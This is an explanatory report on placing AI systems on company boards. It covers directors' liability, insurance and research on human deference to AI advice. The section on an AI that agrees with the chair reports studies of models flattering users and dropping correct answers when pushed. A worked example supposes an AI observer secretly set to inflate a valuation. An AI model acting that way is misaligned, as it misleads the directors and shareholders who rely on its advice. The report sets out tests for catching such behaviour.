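British law can treat someone as a director without an appointment. Section 250 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a director as anyone "occupying the position of director, by whatever name called", according to Company Record's *Shadow Directors and the People the Register Doesn't Name*. A person who does the job without a valid appointment is known as a de facto director. Kingsley Napley (2020) explains that the test is whether the person takes on responsibilities that only a director could perform. Preparing a valuation would not normally meet it, but negotiating a purchase on the board's behalf might.

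A shareholder that works through an AI observer is more likely to be a shadow director. Section 251 of the Act defines a shadow director as a person whose "directions or instructions" the board is accustomed to follow. Software is not a person, so it cannot be a shadow director, but whoever configured it could be if a board that habitually follows the software is in effect following them.

No simple rule settles who is liable, but control over the particular advice should matter most. If the shareholder tells its system to recommend the purchase and the directors obey as usual, the system only delivers the shareholder's instructions. If the shareholder set up the system a year ago and has not touched it since, the link between the shareholder and the advice is weaker. A developer such as OpenAI, which knows nothing about the purchase, has hardly instructed the board. Bell raises a similar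 distinction between a public system that its provider controls and a closed one that the company using it can configure.

The lawyer Simon Witney thinks it is quite hard to become a shadow director, because the board must habitually follow the person's directions, not just ask for advice. The English Court of Appeal made it somewhat easier in Secretary of State v Deverell, where it held that advice can amount to a direction and that the board need not have surrendered its own judgment. But an Australian court found in Buzzle v Apple (2010) that Apple was not a shadow director of a struggling retailer, although it was the retailer's main supplier and a major creditor. The retailer's directors had good commercial reasons to do as Apple wished, but they still made the decisions themselves.

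Section 251 exempts advice that a person gives "in a professional capacity". A law firm or consultancy that advises through its own AI system could probably rely on this exception, but a shareholder selling its own business could not easily do so. The section also largely exempts parent companies that direct their subsidiaries, but a 40% stake does not normally make a shareholder a parent.

In Britain, shadow directors have been subject to directors' general duties since 2015, as ICAEW's *Shadow directors must face up to risks* explains, and courts can ban them from running companies. The Act also requires shareholders to approve a large purchase of property from a director or shadow director. Without that approval, the company in the invented example could usually cancel the deal and reclaim its $200 million.

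The test in Delaware is instead whether the shareholder controls the company. Under the 2025 statute on deals with controlling shareholders, a minority shareholder has control only if it holds at least a third of the votes and has managerial authority equivalent to a majority owner's. The shareholder in the example has enough votes. If the board always obeyed an AI system, that would be evidence of such authority, though probably not enough by itself.

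Someone who doesn't control a company can still be liable for knowingly helping its directors breach their duties. The investment bank RBC advised the board of the ambulance company Rural/Metro on its sale while trying to win business from the buyer, and it misled the board about the company's value. In 2014 a Delaware judge ordered RBC to pay about $76 million. The directors had already settled for far less. A shareholder that secretly instructed its AI observer to inflate a valuation would risk similar liability, but one that merely supplied optimistic forecasts might not.

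### Observers

The leading American case on observers' liability is *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals*. Tibet sold three million shares to the public at $5.50 each without telling investors that its operating company had defaulted on a government loan or that the Chinese authorities had frozen the company's assets. The share price collapsed after a bank auctioned the assets. Investors sued, among others, two men whom the offering document named as non-voting observers.

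The plaintiffs relied on section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes directors liable for false statements and omissions in registration statements without proof of intent. The section also covers people "performing similar functions". The trial judge thought a jury might find that this included the board observers, because the registration statement said they could "significantly influence" the board. He reasoned that someone with that much influence might matter more than a director with one vote.

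The appeal court disagreed. Hardiman (2019), in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, wrote that directors are defined by their formal power to manage the company and by the duties that come with it. The observers had neither. They could not vote, they represented the bank that had arranged the offering, and shareholders could not remove them.

The ruling is reassuring for an investor that supplies an AI observer, but it is narrow. It concerns one section of one statute, and the court considered only how the offering document described the observers. It does not protect an observer who commits fraud or breaks a confidentiality agreement. Hardiman also wrote that the title of observer would not have protected the two men from liability if the document had given them powers like a director's. A company that gives its AI observer a veto like VITAL's, and describes it to investors,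 could therefore expose whoever exercises that veto to liability.

### Software suppliers

A company that wants to recover losses caused by an AI system's bad advice would normally look first at its contract with the supplier. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's total liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. Under that limit, a company that paid $500,000 a year for the system could recover at most about 0.4% of a $120 million write-down. Many contracts also state that the output is not professional advice.

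Courts do not always enforce such limits. A supplier generally cannot exclude liability for its own fraud, and English courts can strike out unreasonable limits in standard terms. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit for specific failures, such as leaking board papers or changing the model without notice, but few suppliers would agree to cover the price of every acquisition their software is used to assess.

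In the invented example, the company may not have a contract with the software's developer, because the shareholder built the observer and chose the model. Without a contract, the company would have to sue for negligence, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone the defendant had no dealings with.

Product liability law is unlikely to help a company that loses money by following bad AI advice. It allows people to claim for harm from a defective product without proving carelessness, but it mainly covers injury and damage to property. In the United States, a rule against recovering purely economic losses blocks most claims over a bad investment. A new European Union directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, for losses such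 as injury, property damage and destroyed personal data, so a company that overpaid for a business could not use it to recover the money.

### Insurance and AI exclusions

Directors' and officers' insurance usually has three parts. The first pays directors when the company cannot cover their costs, the second reimburses the company when it does, and the third protects the company itself, often only against claims about its shares.

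Insurance that pays directors directly matters most when shareholders sue on the company's behalf. The Delaware Code's *§ 145. Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents* (2023) lets a company reimburse directors for most claims by outsiders. In a suit on the company's behalf, an insurer can pay both the directors' legal costs and the settlement, but the company can generally pay only the legal costs, since it would be paying the settlement to itself.

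An insurance policy that does not mention AI would normally cover a claim that directors relied carelessly on an AI system, because the claim is still about the directors' decision. Policies usually exclude fraud and illegal personal profit, but the exclusion often applies only after a court has made a final finding. Human observers are not always insured, so an investor's employee who attends alongside an AI observer should check whether they are covered.

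Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including directors' and officers' cover. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. With wording that broad, an insurer could refuse a claim over the $200 million purchase because shareholders alleged that the directors had trusted the observer, even if the directors had also read three other reports. They could lose cover for their legal costs as well as for any settlement. It is unclear how many policies include the exclusion.

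Other AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026 apply to general liability insurance, which covers harms such as injuries to customers, so they would not affect this claim. Before it seats an AI system, a board should ask its broker to check every layer of its directors' cover for AI wording. The board could try to limit any exclusion to AI products that the company sells. Montagnani and Passador expect insurers to examine how boards oversee AI, so a record of testing may help the board negotiate.

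### Tracing the $120 million

The write-down combines the original $50 million overpayment with a later $70 million fall in value, from $150 million to $80 million, which might have happened whatever the price paid. A write-down is an accounting entry and does not prove what the business was worth two years earlier. The other shareholders would need evidence of that earlier value, such as an independent valuation or the system's change log.

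The other shareholders together own 60% of the company, so they bear $72 million of the $120 million loss. The large shareholder bears the remaining $48 million, but it received $200 million for a business now worth $80 million. It is $72 million better off than if it had kept the business, which is the amount the other shareholders lost.

The table assumes a Delaware company whose nine directors were honest and had no stake in the sale. No independent committee negotiated the deal, and the other shareholders did not vote on it.

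| Who could be sued | Ground | Main defence | Likely payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine directors | Gross negligence in accepting the valuation | The company's exemption from damages for carelessness | Little or nothing of their own |
| The shareholder, if it controls the company | Selling at an unfair price | The price was fair | $50 million, possibly more |
| The shareholder, if it does not | Fraud, a broken promise of neutrality, or knowingly helping directors breach their duties | It was free to bargain for itself, and the board knew it had built the system | Up to about $50 million with strong evidence, otherwise nothing |
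| The shareholder's employee who attended with the system | Fraud or misuse of confidential information | No vote and no director's duties | Probably nothing |
| The model's developer | Negligence | No contract with the company, and the loss is purely financial | Probably nothing |

The company's insurer might contribute to a settlement with the directors, unless the policy has an AI exclusion. In Britain the directors would be more exposed, because the Companies Act does not allow a company to exempt them from liability for negligence. A court can still excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, but directors who let the seller's system value the business would struggle to show that they had acted reasonably.

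If the shareholder repaid the $50 million overpayment, the money would go to the company. The other shareholders would recover their 60% of it, or $30 million, and would still be down $42 million. They would recover the whole $72 million only if a court reversed the sale or awarded an equivalent sum. Courts rarely do either for an honest mistake, but they are more willing to when a seller has deceived the buyer.

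Unless a court finds control, deceit or a broken promise, the other shareholders would probably bear most of the loss. A written promise that the system would not favour its supplier could therefore be worth more to them than a claim against all nine directors. The model wording for the seat lets the chair exclude the system from the deal but does not include that promise, so the company's lawyers would have to add it. The shareholders also need to act quickly, because Delaware courts generally allow three years from the wrong itself, with extra time if someone concealed it, and two had passed before the write-down.

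## Measuring and limiting the board's deference

Since the other shareholders in the $200 million purchase could expect to recover little in court, their best protection is a board that catches bad advice before it votes. Directors have a legal duty to decide for themselves. But minutes rarely show whether nine people reached the AI's conclusion independently or just adopted it, so a board that wants to know has to measure its deference to the AI.

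### Why directors defer

A busy director who finds a clear two-page AI analysis on top of a 300-page board pack may feel that most of the work is done. The analysis also reads well whether or not it is right. AI advice contains fewer signs of doubt than advice from human experts, who hesitate, qualify what they say or admit ignorance. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) explains that these signals prompt people to question what they hear.

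Directors may also fear being blamed for overruling the AI. If they reject its advice and the company loses money, a document shows that they were warned, whereas if they follow it and the company loses money, they all made the same mistake on the same advice. Requiring the board to record its reasons only when it rejects the AI's advice adds to this fear, because directors can then avoid explaining themselves by agreeing.

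### How strong the pull is

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and all could answer "I don't know". The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort.

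In the second experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI who faced the same stakes declined 41% of the time. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on screen without participants asking for it, and its effect was just as large.

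Answering film trivia is very different from deciding on a merger, the participants worked alone for very little money, and a board's AI would usually be right. The result still matters to boards because "I don't know" is often a good answer for a director to give, as it leads to a postponed vote or a request for better figures.

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of Wharton gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the intuitive answer tends to be wrong, and secretly controlled whether a chatbot answered correctly. People working alone got about 46% right in the first experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reported that people who consulted the chatbot followed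 its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

People can learn to discount a bad adviser if someone tells them when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five science and logic questions with an AI instructed to argue for a preassigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt about 95% sure of.

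Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation gave way to a previously reliable AI 67% of the time and to an unreliable one 21% of the time. Students without that feedback gave way 38% and 48% of the time, respectively, a difference that chance could explain. Boards often wait years for results, so they are much closer to the students without feedback.

Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation changed students' minds 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line message stating the AI's answer. This is a reason to be cautious about an observer that talks in meetings, though a full written report might be more persuasive than the one-line message was. In another experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, so a director with 30 years in the industry might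 be more persuasive than they were.

Some people defer too little. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes research which found that people make less use of good advice than they could. A board that trained its directors to distrust all of the AI's advice would be paying for advice it did not use.

### An AI that agrees with the chair

An AI system can also fail a board by deferring to its most powerful member. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Users encourage it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality than less flattering ones, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the flattering model again.

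*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a small OpenAI model in its default state with the same model instructed to put accuracy before agreement. On one set of questions, the default version agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time and the instructed version 54.8%. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the default version was accurate 59.6% of the time and the instructed version 81.9%.

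Naveed and Fain then had about 400 people use one of several versions of an AI to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. A board that surveys its directors on how much they like an AI may therefore choose one that flatters them.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) ran a test closer to company life in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*. They gave four models from late 2025 a plan for a product to address a global loneliness epidemic. In the plan, managers defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month, and three of the four models accepted the target without comment. When managers demanded that half the customers switch from bottles to tubes while bottle sales stayed at 100%, two models objected clearly, one objected and then tried to make the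 plan work, and one complied. The researchers used only one scenario of each kind, and newer models may behave differently.

Flattery does more damage on a board than in private because the other directors may count the AI as a second opinion. Suppose the chair is right 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the AI 75%. If they judge independently and agree, the chance that they are right is

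(0.65 × 0.75) ÷ (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25) ≈ 0.85

If the AI has picked up the chair's view and repeated it, the chance is still 65%, but the directors would feel 85% sure based on one person's opinion. This can happen without the AI hearing the chair speak, because the papers, the stored record of earlier meetings or the wording of the question may make the chair's preference obvious.

### An AI that disagrees on purpose

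Some boards ask one director to play devil's advocate and argue against a proposal. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research that found people in this role often argue weakly for views they don't hold. It also cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' decisions about risk under some conditions.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried this in groups with unequal power. They put 96 Korean volunteers into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors. Each group chose a person to promote or a contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards the safe option and the junior towards a bold one. In some discussions an AI posted a counterargument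 after every eight messages.

The counterarguments made the atmosphere more open and the juniors somewhat more satisfied. But across all the discussions, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. In another version, the junior could send objections privately to the AI, which posted them as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. A board should therefore be careful about using AI to pass on a nervous director's doubts anonymously.

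This experiment resembles a board more closely than the others do, with a small group, a hierarchy and a choice that has no obvious right answer. Without an obvious right answer, however, it cannot show whether the AI improved the decisions. The groups were also strangers typing to each other for 20 minutes. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which also tested an AI devil's advocate, seniors found the AI less useful as time went on. Directors would probably tire even faster of a system that objected to every agenda item.

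An AI that supplies facts and leaves the opinions to people may be a better model. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested such an AI with teams of four or five baseball fans who discussed and forecast games. In half the discussions, the AI followed the chat, identified missing information, looked it up and posted it with a source. Teams picked the winner 76.4% of the time with the AI and 60.0% without it. The AI made no measurable difference to forecasts of the total number of runs, which the fans were bad at anyway. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which develops such systems, and the participants were baseball fans with no money at stake, not directors. But the setting resembles a meeting, and the result suggests that an AI can help a group a good deal without recommending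 anything.

### When nine weaker judges beat a better one

If the AI is more accurate than every director, following it seems obviously right. It can still make the board worse, because a majority of independent people is more accurate than any one of them. For an odd number of directors *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 to *n*

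where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* directors from *n*. With nine directors who are each right 65% of the time, the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right are 21.9%, 27.2%, 21.6%, 10.0% and 2.1%. These add up to about 83%. If all nine follow an AI that is right 75% of the time, the board is right 75% of the time.

A little deference does no harm. The table shows what happens when some directors copy the AI and the rest judge for themselves, assuming the AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

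| Directors who copy the AI | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 or more | 75% |

One or two copies bring the AI's knowledge into the vote. With five copies, the AI decides every vote, whatever the other four directors think. The directors could do better still by forming their own views first and letting the AI sway them only when they split five to four, which would make them right about 86% of the time.

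This argument is weak because it assumes that directors judge independently. They read the same papers, hear the same presentation and often have similar careers, so they tend to be wrong together. Suppose that on some decisions all nine rely on the same information and vote the same way, and are right 65% of the time. On the rest, they judge independently. If the first kind makes up more than about 44% of decisions, the board's majority is less accurate than the AI. In the $200 million purchase, nine directors who all start from the seller's forecasts are little more accurate together than one director would be.

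The advantage also disappears if the AI is good enough. In the Kickstarter experiment, the best human was right on about 60% of pairs. A majority of nine independent people with that accuracy would be right only 73% of the time, so they should have followed the best model, which was right 79% of the time. Separate human views can still improve on a more accurate AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time and each director 65%, the board does best by overruling the AI only when at least seven of the nine directors disagree with it, which makes the board right about 92% of the time.

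### A before-and-after test

To measure deference, a board needs to know what its directors thought before they saw the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game in which players act as city managers, make a first forecast, receive advice and then submit a final forecast.

A board can do the same with yes-or-no questions whose answers the organiser knows and the directors don't. Some can come from the accuracy trial before the appointment, and others from puzzles like those of Weidmann and colleagues, in which each group member holds different clues and nobody can solve the problem alone. These puzzles also give the chair practice in asking questions, which the most successful leaders in that research did more often.

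Each director privately records an answer, sees the AI's answer and records a final one. Only the cases in which the director first disagreed with the AI count, because agreement reveals nothing about deference. Suppose one exercise produces 60 of these:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Director first disagreed | 40 | 20 |
| Director switched to the AI's answer | 32 | 14 |
| Share who switched | 80% | 70% |

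The AI helped these directors, who went from 20 right answers out of 60 to 38. But the 20 they first got right were the ones the AI got wrong, so they would have had 40 if they had followed it every time. Their judgment about when to trust the AI added nothing, because they switched to its answer almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

The ten-point gap between 80% and 70% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 12 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −14 to 34 points. The real uncertainty is larger because several directors answer the same question and may fall for the same argument. The board would need roughly 350 disagreements to estimate the gap to within about ten points either way. If nine directors answer 20 questions a quarter and disagree with the AI on a third of them, that takes about a year and a half.

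Most board papers do not have yes-or-no answers. For these, the board can compare the directors' written reasons with the AI's report. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a quarter of the plans that people submitted after receiving AI advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of the plans by people who had not received it. Similar wording is an easy-to-check warning sign that a director may have stopped thinking, though it does not prove it.

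The board should test the AI for flattery at the same time. It can reuse the paired test for bias towards a shareholder, giving the AI versions of a board paper in which the chair favours the proposal, opposes it or expresses no view. In a second test, the chair objects to a correct answer without offering new evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which models abandoned a correct answer in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed.

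### Choosing among the checks

The evidence for the most common checks is uneven, and much of it comes from settings unlike a boardroom.

| Check | Evidence that it reduces deference | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Directors record a view before the advice | Indirect, but it preserves independent views and makes deference measurable | A few minutes per item; the notes may become evidence in a lawsuit |
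| The AI speaks last | Indirect; advice shown from the start nearly eliminated "I don't know" | Less time to check the advice |
| Planted errors in exercises | Fairly good; feedback helped people reject bad advice | Preparation time; directors may become too suspicious |
| An assigned human opponent | Mixed; people argue weakly for views they don't hold | One director's time on each major item |
| Written reasons for following as well as rejecting | Some, from older research on accountability and automated aids | Reasons can become a formality |
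| Periodic meetings without the AI | Mostly argument | The board loses the AI's help at those meetings |

Recording directors' views before they see the AI's report is the best place to start, because it takes little effort and the other checks are hard to judge without it. Directors can still get the report three days before the meeting if the software releases it to each of them only after they have entered a view. Some directors may stick to a first answer because they have written it down, so the form should ask for a probability, which is easier to revise than a yes or no.

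An AI that speaks last is less likely to steer the directors, but if it has followed the discussion, it is more likely to echo the chair. The board can avoid this by having the AI write its opinion from the board papers alone and keeping that opinion sealed until the directors have recorded their views. The AI can supply facts earlier, as the baseball system did.

Planted errors give directors feedback they otherwise lack. The organiser should tell directors that some of the advice will be wrong, show them the right answers soon afterwards, and never put a false figure into the papers for a real decision. In the Wharton research, people who received immediate feedback and a reward for accuracy were far more likely to override bad advice.

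Two simpler measures may also help: warning directors that the AI can be wrong, and telling them how accurate it has been. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments with medical decisions that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people trying to detect lies did worse with a poor AI adviser than they would have done alone, until the researchers told them how accurate it was. A board can print the AI's record at the top of each report, for example "right on 41 of 60 forecasts".

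Requiring written reasons only works if directors write them without AI and do so whether they follow or reject the AI's advice. A director who follows the advice should have to name the part of the AI's argument that persuaded them and one fact they checked elsewhere.

A human opponent is most useful when that director already has doubts, which the chair can see from the recorded first views. No director should have to take the role on every deal. The board also benefits from meeting without the AI once or twice a year, on items important enough for directors to prepare properly. If directors find they can no longer question a valuation unaided, the board has become dependent on the system.

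### What should suspend the seat

The board should set the threshold before the first exercise, when nobody knows who will look bad. One reasonable rule is to suspend the seat if, over two exercises in a row, directors abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one more than half the time and the gap between the two switching rates is below 20 points. Both numbers are judgment calls, and a board that makes riskier decisions might choose stricter ones.

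The directors in the example would fail both parts on their first attempt, with a wrong-switch rate of 70% and a gap of ten points. Twenty cases are too few to act on, but a second exercise with the same result would bring the total to 28 wrong switches out of 40. The true rate would then plausibly lie between about 56% and 84%, and the result would be hard to attribute to chance.

The board needs a separate trigger for suspending an AI that tells directors what they want to hear, because training the directors better cannot fix that fault. If the AI drops a correct recommendation in more than one in ten tests merely because the chair objects, the board should suspend it immediately and keep it suspended until a changed configuration passes the same test.

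A board that suspends the system from meetings can still use it as a written adviser, with directors opening its opinion only after recording their own. If they still switch to its opinion indiscriminately, the board can restrict it to supplying sourced facts. If one or two directors account for most of the wrong switches, they need training or more time to prepare, and removing the AI from everyone else would be an overreaction.

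The exercises may also show that directors almost never change their minds, even when the AI is right. Such a board is not at risk of deferring too much, but it has little reason to renew the AI's seat.
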